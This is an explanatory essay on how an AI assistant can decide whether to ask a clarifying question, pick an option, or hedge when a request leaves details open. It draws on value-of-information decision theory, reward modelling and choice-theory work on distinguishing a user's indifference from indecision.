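# Telling indifference from ignorance when an AI assistant is unsure what a user wants

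## What the assistant does not know, and its three possible responses

An AI assistant is a program that carries out requests in ordinary language. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate more. Many can also act for the user, for example by searching a calendar, filling in a form or placing an order. People rarely state everything the assistant needs to know. A request is *underspecified* when it leaves open at least one detail that the assistant must settle to act.

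Computer scientists have long studied when a machine should ask its user a clarifying question. The decision is difficult partly because a user who leaves out a detail may not mind how the assistant fills it in, or may mind a great deal and have forgotten to mention it. An assistant that cannot tell which is the case will ask unnecessary questions or guess when it should have asked.

### One request, four open details

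Suppose an office worker types "book a meeting room for Tuesday". Her calendar shows a meeting that day from ten to eleven, with six people invited. The booking form has fields for the floor, the equipment, the number of seats and the layout, none of which she mentioned.

- Floor. Rooms are free on the second floor and the fourth, and she would be just as happy with either. This is *indifference*: the user would be equally content with any of the options left open.
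- Equipment. Most rooms have either a video screen or a whiteboard. A colleague has told her in the corridor that he will join by video, so she needs the screen, but no file or calendar entry shows it. This is *ignorance*: the user does care which option the assistant takes, and the assistant does not know which. (The ignorance is the assistant's. She knows perfectly well.)
- Seats. She needs at least six, and the invitation list gives the number away. This is a *guessable detail*, one that matters to the user but that the assistant can infer reliably without asking.
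- Layout. The chairs can stand in rows or around one table. She has not decided whether to present figures or to let the group talk, so she has no answer yet, though the choice may matter on the day. This is an *unformed preference*.

Indifference always has limits. A user who does not mind which of two floors her room is on would still mind a room in another building. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these limits. It describes a user by listing only the preferences the person holds, and the assistant may make any *reasonable* assumption about anything not listed.

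Whether a detail can be guessed depends as much on the assistant as on the detail. Without access to the calendar, the assistant would be ignorant of the number of seats. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) concerns requirements that users expect an agent to meet but never state. In one of its examples, a user asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment, and the agent should perhaps still let emergency contacts through. How reliable an inference must be is a matter of convention. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) uses a high threshold, counting a model as having guessed an unstated requirement only if it meets that requirement with at least 98% accuracy.

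An unformed preference differs from ignorance because the user does not have an answer yet. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a novice buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the ridges on the sole. Asking her which depth she wants is useless until someone explains what it does. For other features, buyers need examples rather than explanations, because they recognise what they like only when they see it. Most people can state a budget, however, as soon as someone asks.

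Some of these distinctions fit into a simple formula. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, have a language model rate each removable piece of a task description on two scales, with the values 0, 0.5 and 1. *Criticality* is whether the task would fail without the piece, and *guessability* is whether an agent could infer it from context. The priority of the piece is then

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

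The floor gets 0 because its criticality is 0. The seats also get 0, since 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the equipment gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If the layout matters, it gets 1 as well, so the formula does not separate ignorance from an unformed preference. The formula also measures only task failure, but the user cares about more than that, since the assistant could succeed in booking a room she dislikes.

### Why indifference and ignorance look alike

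In the request itself, the floor and the equipment are indistinguishable: she typed nothing about either. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts this with ambiguity, where the competing readings are there in the words. "Tuesday" might mean this week or next, and a careful reader can see that it might. A missing fact leaves no such trace. (The paper keeps the word "underspecified" for missing facts. In the wider sense used here, an unclear "Tuesday" leaves a detail open too.)

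An assistant could try to forecast what she would choose. Say that she has booked forty rooms before, twenty on each floor, so the forecast for the floor is an even split. She has never booked a room for this kind of meeting, but half of her colleagues take a screen and half take a whiteboard, so the forecast for the equipment is also an even split. The assistant should respond differently to the two questions even though the forecasts are the same.

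*Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a research programme without experiments, argues that a home assistant should estimate how far it can trust its forecast of what a person will choose, and where that forecast came from. If a long record shows that the person's choices vary, the assistant can go ahead with a likely option that is easy to undo. If the forecast rests on other people's habits or on very little data, it should ask. Statisticians call variation in the thing itself *aleatoric* uncertainty and lack of knowledge about it *epistemic* uncertainty.

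This helps, but a varied record is only weak evidence of indifference. She may take the second floor whenever a client visits and the fourth otherwise, while the assistant doesn't know which meetings involve clients. An and colleagues mention both hidden reasons like this and true indifference as cases where more data may never produce a stable forecast. The two are quite different for the user, however, and the assistant could uncover the hidden reason here with a single question about clients.

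The inference fails in the other direction too. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person with no preference between a tangerine phone case and a pewter one need not choose each half of the time. Similarly, someone who does not care which floor they book may choose the second floor forty times out of forty if the form lists it first. A lopsided record can therefore come from habit, menu order or a strong preference.

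Even a system designed to sort kinds of uncertainty can group undecided users with indifferent ones. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) includes instructions for labelling what an agent does not know. The instructions apply the label "aleatoric" both to a user who still has to choose between two colours and to a user who says "I don't care". The agent still needs an answer from the first user but already has one from the second.

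### Ask, pick or hedge

An assistant facing an open detail can *ask* a clarifying question to settle it, *pick* one option and proceed without asking, or *hedge* by giving several options or finding one that is acceptable under every likely preference. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same division. In its example, a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won. The assistant can ask whether the user means the men's team or the women's, answer for one of them, or answer for both.

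None of the three responses is always best, and Berant and colleagues stress that the setting matters as well as the request. A list of answers is a nuisance on a small screen or when read aloud. Some users dislike long replies, and others dislike being drawn into a conversation. When little is at stake, users may want only a best guess.

The meeting room shows how the three responses fare with each kind of detail.

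| Open detail | Ask | Pick | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor (indifference) | She answers "either" and has lost a minute | Right whichever floor it is | Gives her a choice she did not want |
| Equipment (ignorance) | Brings out the missing fact | A coin toss | Works if a room with both is free |
| Seats (guessable detail) | The calendar already had the answer | Right, if the invitation list is complete | Takes a bigger room than she needs |
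| Layout (unformed preference) | She may have no answer | Sets a default she may regret | Two floor plans may help her decide |

An assistant that asks questions may ask needless ones. Dutta and colleagues count two kinds: irrelevant questions, about matters outside the user's list of preferences, and repeated questions, about matters already raised or settled. The *cost of asking* is the time, effort and interruption that a question imposes on the user, measured in the same units as the result. Pu and colleagues divide it into the interruption, the delay while work waits for a reply, and the trust an assistant loses by asking too much. The benefit to weigh against it is the *value of information*, which is how much the expected result improves when the assistant learns the answer before it acts.

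A question can also fail because the user cannot answer it. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a writer who wants a "unique tone" for a personal essay but cannot say which. The writer finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and works out what the essay should sound like only by reacting to them. The assistant can help such a user by showing two contrasting drafts instead of asking.

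When the assistant picks, it may guess wrong. If it books the room with the whiteboard, the user may discover the mistake at ten on Tuesday, with her colleague waiting on the line. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents into "ask", "assume" and "unaware". An agent that assumes has recognised the gap and states how it filled it, while an unaware one proceeds with no sign of having noticed. Both are picking, but a wrong guess is easier for the user to catch and correct when the agent states it, provided she reads it.

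Hedging can dilute an answer. A reply that covers every reading of a question is longer and says less about the one the user had in mind, and an essay halfway between formal and intimate may please nobody. Sometimes, though, hedging has almost no drawback. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group choosing an apartment when one comparison between its members' preferences is unknown. If the same apartment is best either way, the assistant has no reason to ask. The paper calls choosing that apartment "acting", and its general rule is to act whenever some option is acceptable under every preference consistent with what the assistant knows. It also describes a problem that none of the three responses can solve. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commuting time limit, learning more about preferences will not produce one, and the assistant has to propose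 a change to the request.

### How a chat model learns to respond

Whether a model asks, picks or hedges depends a good deal on its training, which proceeds in stages. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model reads a large body of text and learns to predict each *token* (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) calls this the fundamental training objective of modern language models. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer the user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, shows a pretrained model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

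*Post-training* turns such a model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses, which teaches it the form of a reply. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The reward can come from people or from an automatic check. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 outlines a similar process and lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

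With human ratings, people compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such pairs to give each response a score, and those scores then serve as the reward. The usual formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry, makes the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 depend only on the gap between their scores r₁ and r₂:

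P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The gap is zero when raters split evenly, whether they all find the responses equally good and toss a coin, or half strongly want one response and half strongly want the other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) observes that this formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. For an assistant meeting a new user, the first case is indifference and the second is ignorance, since the user has a strong preference but the assistant doesn't know which response they want.

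A richer formula gives each response an average value and a spread, but Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of these numbers. If the averages differ by 1 and the combined spread is 2, about 69% of raters prefer the better response. If both numbers were ten times larger, the share would still be 69%, although the choice would matter ten times as much. They solve this by collecting extra labels that record whether each response meets two fixed quality thresholds.

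Part of the loss happens when a rater has to choose, before any formula is applied. Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish indifference, where nothing the person cares about favours either option, from conflict, where strong considerations favour each option (*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*). A forced choice records the same kind of answer for both.

Automatic rewards suit tasks with a known solution. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes the common form, in which a rule compares the model's output with a reference answer. Such a rule gives no credit for a good clarifying question unless someone has written it to do so. Kim and colleagues make a related complaint that training on human preferences usually rewards a complete response in a single turn, as if the first request contained every important detail. This favors picking an interpretation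 over asking the user. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is and whether different rewards reverse it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Decision theory offers a way to work out when a question is worth asking, given the probabilities and the stakes, but not a way to check whether a real system has estimated them correctly. Experiments on human choice address a different uncertainty, whether a person who says "either" is indifferent or merely undecided. In labelled data, the records used to train and score models, annotators may have left a field blank both when the user did not care and when the subject never came up. If so, nobody can tell from the record which was the case.

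Benchmarks test finished systems. The most informative ones for this purpose use *matched pairs* of nearly identical tasks, where a missing detail blocks action in the first task but not the second. A system that always asks does well on the first and fails the second. Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change only its rule for when to ask, which lets them attribute a difference in results to the rule. Training experiments change the model itself, but whoever designs the reward has already decided which questions count as useful.

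Much of this work relies on a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user, usually with a hidden list of preferences. Dutta and colleagues built one that answers from its list and replies to any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment". The researcher therefore knows exactly which details matter, which is never true with a real person. However, the researcher has built in the indifference, and a simulated user may not behave like someone who really does not mind.

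Studies with people and records of live use come closest to practice, and developers' written rules describe what companies want their assistants to do. This evidence usually doesn't include the user's hidden preference. If the office worker never complains about the fourth floor, she may not mind it, or she may have changed the booking herself.

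## Decision theory: when a question is worth its cost

Statisticians learned to judge the value of a question long before AI assistants existed, because they had to decide whether an experiment was worth its expense. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School published a reference volume on such problems, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, in 1961. In *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of the field, Raiffa (2002) recalls drawing the standard problem for business students as a tree with four moves. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees the outcome, chooses a final act, and then learns the true state of the world. Every path through the tree ends in a known payoff.

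An assistant faces the same decision tree. The experiment is a clarifying question, the outcome is the user's reply, the final act is the booking, and the true state is what the user wanted. The assistant can also book without asking.

Ronald Howard worked out what such an experiment is worth in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory". He imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and considered how much it should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. The spy's report would let the company adjust its bid to the rival's, instead of having to choose the single bid with the highest expected profit without knowing the rival's. The most the company should pay is the resulting increase in expected profit.

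### The derivation

Write θ for what the user wants and b(θ) for the probability the assistant gives to each possibility, which is its *belief*. Write U(a, θ) for the *utility* of action a, meaning how good the result is for a user who wants θ. If the assistant acts now, it needs one action that does well on average across everything the user might want:

V(now) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(a, θ).

Suppose it asks and the user gives reply y. The assistant multiplies the probability of each θ by the chance that a user who wanted θ would have replied y, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives a new belief b(θ | y). The best action may now be a different one:

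V(y) = max over a of Σ b(θ | y) U(a, θ).

Before asking, the assistant does not know which reply will come, so it averages V(y) over the replies, weighting each by its probability P(y). The value of information is the gain over acting now, and the cost of asking, c, comes off that:

net value of asking = Σ P(y) V(y) − V(now) − c.

The assistant should ask a question when its net value is above zero. *Value of Information* (2026) sets out the same derivation for agents built on language models, with a fixed cost for each question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate beliefs, likely replies and utilities, but set the cost of asking in advance.

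Leaving c aside, the value of asking is never negative. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) gives a short proof. The assistant can ignore any reply and do what it would have done anyway, which earns V(now) on average. Choosing the best action after each reply does at least as well on average.

A question is worth nothing if no reply would lead to a better result. This happens when one option is best whatever the user wants, like the apartment in the example from Li and colleagues. It also happens when the user is indifferent. An office worker who doesn't mind which floor is booked may still answer "second", and the assistant may then book the second floor when it would otherwise have booked the fourth. The reply changes the booking without making her better off.

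An assistant may have other reasons to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists authorization among the things an answer can change. An assistant that is certain which room the user wants might still need her permission to pay for it.

### Two options and a user who may not mind

Suppose the assistant is choosing between options A and B. With probability p the user cares which one she gets, and if she cares, she is equally likely to want either. The result is worth 1 if she gets the option she wants or is indifferent, and 0 otherwise.

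The assistant has no reason to favour either option, so suppose it picks A. This goes wrong only if she wants B, which has probability p/2, so picking is worth 1 − p/2. If the assistant asks, she answers "A", "B" or "either", and every answer leads to a result worth 1, so asking is worth 1 − c, where c is the cost of the question. The value of information is p/2, so the assistant should ask only if p > 2c.

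The cost c is a fraction of what a wrong choice would waste. If the wrong room would waste twenty minutes of the office worker's time and a question takes one minute, c is 0.05, and the assistant should ask whenever the chance that she cares is above 10%. If the wrong room would waste only four minutes, c is 0.25 and the chance has to be above 50%.

The assistant may also have a hedge worth 0.8 to everyone, such as a distant room with both a screen and a whiteboard. With p = 0.6 and c = 0.25, picking is worth 0.70, asking 0.75 and hedging 0.80. An assistant that compared only picking and asking would ask an unnecessary question. The hedge raises V(now) from 0.70 to 0.80, so the most a question can add falls from 0.30 to 0.20, which is less than c.

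Often the user can also correct a mistake afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier work on clarification generally treats the conversation as over once the assistant has acted. Their own comparison includes what the assistant would learn from a correction in the value of acting. In the example, suppose that having to make a correction reduces the value to the user by k. She makes one only if the assistant picked wrongly, so the value of picking is now 1 − pk/2. With p = 0.6 and k = 0.3, this is 0.91, which is higher than the value of asking or hedging.

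| Chance that the user cares (p) | Pick | Ask (c = 0.25) | Hedge | Pick, then correct if wrong (k = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Every user has to answer a question, including those who don't mind which option they get, but only users who got the wrong option have to make a correction. If a share p of users care and a guess is wrong for half of them, asking reduces the total burden on users only when a correction is more than 2/p times as burdensome as a question. That threshold is about 3.3 times at p = 0.6, and still 2 times if every user cares.

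This favours acting first wherever mistakes are easy to undo, but only if the user notices them in time. If she notices only half of the wrong picks, the 0.91 falls to about 0.81. If she finds out at ten on Tuesday, when every other room is taken, k is effectively 1 and the formula is again 1 − p/2.

People seem to weigh questions in roughly this way, at least in imagined situations. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 participants how they would answer questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list the drinks of one kind, list everything, or ask what the customer wanted. Listing everything covers either preference, but the answer gets longer as the menu does. When the customer was equally likely to want either kind, participants tended to list everything if the menu was short and were more likely to ask if it was long.

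In a second experiment, 120 participants rated how likely they were to act or ask when a friend told them to do something, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. Adding a second possible cabinet, or a similar ambiguity, raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100. Adding a third made no measurable difference, although a guess among three is wrong more often than a guess between two. Making mistakes more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised the rating for asking by only 4 or 5 points. The ratings shifted in the direction the theory recommends, but participants responded much more to whether there was any doubt than to how much there was or how serious a mistake would be.

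### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied expected utility to office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the program can take the next step. His twelve principles include that a system should ask about important uncertainties but consider how much needless questions bother people, that designers should limit the harm from wrong guesses, and that a system should do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain.

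Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each response one utility for the case where she wanted the service and another for the case where she did not. Each response's expected utility is then a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the best response is the one whose line is highest at the estimated probability.

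Suppose the right response is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a question 0.8 in either case. LookOut should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants it to act is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. If a question were worth less than 0.5, LookOut should never ask. The thresholds also depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the probability has to be higher before LookOut opens one.

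LookOut acts when the user probably wants the service, whereas in the A/B example p is the chance that the user cares which option she gets, and a high p is a reason to ask. Horvitz's four outcomes don't include a user who would be equally happy with or without the appointment. A designer could add her as a third case with equal utilities, but the system would then need to estimate how likely that case is, and a classifier trained on whether people scheduled something has no examples of it.

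LookOut also hedged when it could not work out the day and time of a meeting from an email. It opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest.

### Why uncertainty does not measure stakes

A common shortcut is to ask whichever question should remove the most uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a certain outcome has zero, and in general

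H = −Σ P log₂ P,

summed over the possible outcomes. The expected fall in entropy from a question is its *information gain*.

If indifferent users pick between A and B at random, the chance that a user picks A is p/2, from users who want A, plus (1 − p)/2, from users who don't mind. These add up to one half, so the entropy of the choice is one bit whatever p is. Entropy is the same for a user who never cares as for one who always cares, even though a question is worth 0 to the first and 0.5 to the second. No entropy threshold can separate indifference from ignorance here, because entropy doesn't measure the chance that the choice matters to the user.

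Measuring uncertainty about what she wants, instead of what she will choose, does not fix this. The entropy over the three possibilities (she wants A, she wants B, or she doesn't mind) depends on p, but it does not track the value of the question. It peaks at p = 2/3 and then falls, while the value keeps rising until p = 1. It is also one bit both at p = 1 and at p ≈ 0.23, where the question is worth about 0.11.

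Tuisov shows that information gain equals the value of the next observation exactly when the final act is to announce a probability for each possibility and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. An assistant booking a room doesn't face such a penalty, though a weather forecaster might. For other tasks, Tuisov proves that choosing by information gain can yield only an arbitrarily small fraction of the best available value. When losses have a ceiling, an observation that reveals very little about what matters to the decision can't be worth much, but the converse isn't guaranteed.

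In the meeting room example, the office worker has booked each of the two floors half of the time and does not mind which she gets, so asking about the floor resolves one bit of uncertainty. Suppose that nine in ten people in her position need a screen and the tenth needs a whiteboard. Asking about the equipment resolves only 0.47 bits, so an assistant that chooses questions by entropy asks about the floor, even though the equipment question would remove a one-in-ten chance of booking a useless room.

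Some systems weight uncertainty by importance. *SAILOR* (2026), which asks users for the missing parameters of an optimisation problem, multiplies the information gain of each question by 0.5 + 0.5s, where s is the importance of the parameter on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant ensures that uncertainty always counts, so even a parameter of no importance keeps half its score. With these weights the floor would score 0.50 and the equipment 0.47, and the assistant would still ask about the floor first. A plain product of uncertainty and importance, like the priority formula of Pu and colleagues, would give the floor zero.

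The two measures disagree more often when more of the open details are unimportant. *Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) compared them for medical questions, using 2,000 partly described patients. One rule selected the question with the largest expected fall in entropy, and the other selected the one that most reduced a risk measure weighted by the severity of the possible diseases. They selected different questions in 11.4% of cases. The rate is probably higher for requests such as a picture or a meeting room, which leave open many details that nobody cares about, whereas it usually matters which disease a patient has.

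*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more, however uncertain the assistant is about the food.

### Questions or majority defaults

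So far the assistant has had one open detail and no way to learn about it except by asking. Usually several details are open and a person's tastes go together, so an answer about one is evidence about the others. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this case. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, such as travellers on a budget and travellers who want luxury. Each preference departs from the group's taste with the same small probability, here called the noise. The assistant knows the size of the groups and the noise, but can't ask which group a user belongs to. It asks about k preferences, guesses the other n − k, and gets B of them wrong. The user's utility is

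U = n − k − B.

Asking a question counts against the assistant as much as a wrong guess. Without asking, the assistant would guess that preference correctly at least half of the time, so the answer prevents at most half a mistake on average. A question can therefore be worthwhile only if the answer also improves the assistant's guesses about the user's other preferences.

When users fall into two groups of equal size, one question is often worth asking. With ten preferences and 10% noise, an assistant that asks nothing gets half of them wrong, for a utility of 5. If it asks one question, it guesses that the other nine preferences match the answer and is wrong about each 18% of the time. Subtracting 1 for the question and 1.62 for the expected errors gives a utility of 10 − 1 − 1.62 = 7.38. As noise grows, an answer becomes weaker evidence of the user's group, and the group becomes weaker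 evidence of the user's other preferences. When noise exceeds one third, asking nothing is better than asking once.

When one group is much larger, the assistant may do best on average by asking nothing and treating everyone as part of the majority. With six preferences, no noise, and nine in ten users in the majority, this gives nine users a utility of 6 and the tenth 0, an average of 5.4. Asking one question would identify each user's group perfectly and give all ten a utility of 5. Skipping the question therefore raises the average, but the user with unusual tastes loses 5 so that the other nine can each gain 1. Park and colleagues find that for three or six preferences and a 90% majority, a question isn't worthwhile on average at any noise level.

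They then replace the average with a measure of welfare that gives extra weight to users who do badly. The best guess becomes a mixture of both groups' tastes. As the weight on the worst-off grows, the best number of questions can rise at first, because questions help the assistant recognise the minority, but with any noise it eventually falls. Under the model's penalty for each question, a user who answers all n questions has a utility of n − n − 0 = 0, so asking everything helps no one.

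For an empirical check, Park and colleagues took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not. A decision tree, built to gain as much information as possible, set the order of the questions, and each question counted as 0.3 of a mistake. Average welfare did not rise until the third question, peaked at the fourth and then declined. With a strong weight on the worst-off, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. It did not fall back, because with this penalty a person who answers all ten still keeps a utility of 7. Whether fairness calls for more questions therefore depends on how heavily each question is penalized.

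The sushi data support the trade-off, though the way they were coded favours this result. Each person is coded as having exactly two favourites, so an assistant that has found both knows the other eight answers for certain. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that real assistants don't know the true distribution of tastes, and that some users find questions more of a burden than others do.

The model assumes that every wrong guess reduces the payoff by the same amount, so no user in it is indifferent. Suppose instead that a user cares about only a fraction r of her preferences, so that a wrong guess reduces the payoff by r on average. In the example with ten preferences and 10% noise, asking nothing gives 10 − 5r and asking once gives 9 − 1.62r. Asking is better only if r is above about 0.30. An assistant that assumes every detail matters will therefore ask too many questions of users who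 care about only one or two.

### Questions that pay off later

The derivation above assumes that the assistant acts after one reply, so it undervalues a question whose answer is useful only together with another. Say the assistant has to book either a meeting room or a video link for two colleagues, each independently equally likely to be in London or Leeds that day. The room is right if they are in the same city, and the link is right if they are not. If a right booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, acting now is worth 0.5. Learning where one colleague will be still leaves an even chance, so that question alone is worth nothing. Learning where both will be determines the right booking. At a cost of 0.1 per question, asking both is worth 0.8, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead expects to lose 0.1 by asking either, so it guesses.

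The sushi survey has the same pattern. If the next question in the tree were asked only when that question alone would raise average welfare, the survey would have stopped before the first question and missed the gain at the fourth. M R and colleagues point out more generally that some questions are useful mainly because their answers make a good follow-up possible. For example, the answer to "Will a client be there?" may not affect which room to book until the assistant has also asked which client.

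In Tuisov's full solution, the assistant compares stopping now with asking each possible question, and values each question by assuming it will make the best choice after every reply. Planning this far ahead is rarely practical. With ten candidate questions and three likely replies to each, there are 30 cases after one question, 900 after two and 27,000 after three. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore look only one question ahead and call their estimate "myopic".

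Sometimes a better-worded question removes the problem. The assistant in the London and Leeds example could ask whether the two colleagues will be in the same city, and that single question is worth 0.5. To ask it, the assistant must be able to write its own questions rather than work from a form with one field per fact.

### Where the numbers come from

Somebody has to supply the probabilities, utilities and costs used in the calculation. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two probability thresholds at which it would ask or act. Few people could say offhand how they would rate an unwanted question on a scale from zero to one, so setting the thresholds is probably easier, though it makes the same trade-off implicitly.

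In current research systems, the researchers mostly choose these numbers themselves. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the cost on the length of the user's message. The cost is zero up to a budget, typically 50 words, then rises steadily to 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. A ten-word reply therefore has no cost, even if the question interrupted a meeting, while a hundred-word reply cancels the value of even a perfect answer. In a second test, against methods that ignored cost, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the cost of a question at 0.0005. In the A/B example, that cost would justify asking whenever the chance that the user cares was above one in a thousand.

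Utilities can be just as arbitrary. M R and colleagues had a language model weight every detail of a picture from 0 to 1 by importance. Scores calculated with these weights had a correlation of at least 0.985 with scores that counted every detail equally, and both ranked the systems in the same order. This is reassuring about the scores but is little evidence about indifference, because the procedure for choosing which details to hide from the assistant favoured the important ones.

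Some errors in p hurt the user more than others. Suppose a question lowers the user's payoff by 0.1, so the assistant should ask when p is above 0.2. If it believes p is 0.6 when p is really 0.1, it asks needlessly and the user gets 0.90 instead of 0.95. If it believes p is 0.1 when p is really 0.6, it picks and the user gets 0.70 instead of 0.90. A needless question loses at most 0.1, whereas a wrong pick can lose most of what was at stake. An assistant with only a vague idea of p should therefore lean towards asking in this case. It should lean towards picking when questions are more of a burden or wrong picks are easy to correct.

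Overconfidence makes asking look less useful than it is. An assistant that is 90% sure of what a user wants, but right only 70% of the time, values a question at 0.1 when it is worth 0.3. Raiffa and his colleagues found this overconfidence when they collected probabilities from engineers and marketing specialists. The experts gave ranges that should have contained the true value half of the time but did so only about a third of the time. Raiffa did not think this was a reason to give up on such judgments, and quotes the statistician Leonard Savage: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

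Better estimates would not help when the user has not yet formed a preference. The derivation assumes that the user already has a utility for each option and that a question changes only what the assistant knows. If the office worker has not decided between rows and a single table, there is no settled θ for her reply to reveal. She may say "rows" because the assistant mentioned rows first, and the assistant would then update its belief as if it had learned a preference she already had.

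## Choice theory and experiments on people: indifferent or undecided

Philosophers and economists have looked for behaviour that separates people who are indifferent from people who are undecided.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described the case of true indifference in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". People *choose* when they decide on the basis of reasons. They *pick* when they are strictly indifferent between the options but have to take one, like a shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans. Looking for a reason to prefer one can to its neighbour would only waste the shopper's time. (When an assistant picks, in the sense used earlier, its user need not be indifferent.)

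The office worker can pick a floor in this way, but for the layout of the chairs she has reasons on both sides and has not decided how to weigh them. She may still give the same shrug if a colleague asks about either detail.

### The small-improvement test

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), discuss telling the two cases apart by making one option slightly better and seeing whether that decides the matter.

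Suppose the office worker prefers neither layout, and someone offers her £1 to take the rows. She prefers rows with £1 to rows without it. If she valued the rows and the table equally, she would also prefer rows with £1 to the table, because anything better than one of two equal options is better than the other. If she still cannot say which she prefers, she did not value the two layouts equally. With the floors, however, an offer of £1 to take the second floor would be enough to decide her choice.

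In Chang's example, a person finds that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better than the other. The person finds a slightly more fragrant coffee better than the first coffee, but not better than the tea. Raz and Chang describe such cases differently, but on both views the person is not indifferent between the first coffee and the tea. Raz considers such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Chang thinks they can be compared, and argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

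Critics reply that she may not know which option is better for her. If the table would suit the meeting but she can't foresee that, £1 doesn't remove her doubt. So a failed test rules out indifference but doesn't show whether she has no preference or has one she doesn't know about.

Someone who passes the test by taking the pound isn't necessarily indifferent. She may be undecided and take it just to be done with the question, or she may prefer the table, but by only 50p. The size of the payment therefore matters. A penny may be too little to notice, and £50 would sway almost anyone who was undecided. An experimenter can start with the smallest sum the person would bother to accept when the layouts are the same, then raise it until she switches. If she is indifferent, she will switch at the first sum.

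### What a record of choices can reveal

Economists call a person's preferences *incomplete* when, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Standard theory assumes that this never happens. Danan's *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* explains that this assumption lets economists infer from a person's choice that she considers the chosen option at least as good as the other. Without the assumption, the inference fails, because someone who has to choose will pick an option even if she is undecided.

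Eliaz and Ok (2006) showed in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that choices from several overlapping menus can do better. They assume that a person finds an option acceptable whenever they don't prefer anything else on the menu to it. For the office worker's layouts, this gives the following pattern.

| On offer | Acceptable if she is indifferent | Acceptable if she is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Rows, table | Both | Both |
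| Rows, rows with £1 | Rows with £1 | Rows with £1 |
| Table, rows with £1 | Rows with £1 | Both |
| All three | Rows with £1 | Table, rows with £1 |

When all three are on offer, the undecided person rejects plain rows and keeps the table, although she accepted both when only those two were on offer. In general, a person can be indifferent between two options only if she accepts both or rejects both whenever both are available. If she rejects one and keeps the other on one menu, but accepts the rejected one on another menu that offers both, she is undecided between them.

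The rule needs more data than most records hold, because the observer has to know every option she would have accepted. A booking system, for example, stores only the one she took. The rule also assumes what economists call *regularity*: for any two options she cannot rank, there is a third that she can rank against one but not the other. For example, she can rank rows with £1 against plain rows but not against the table.

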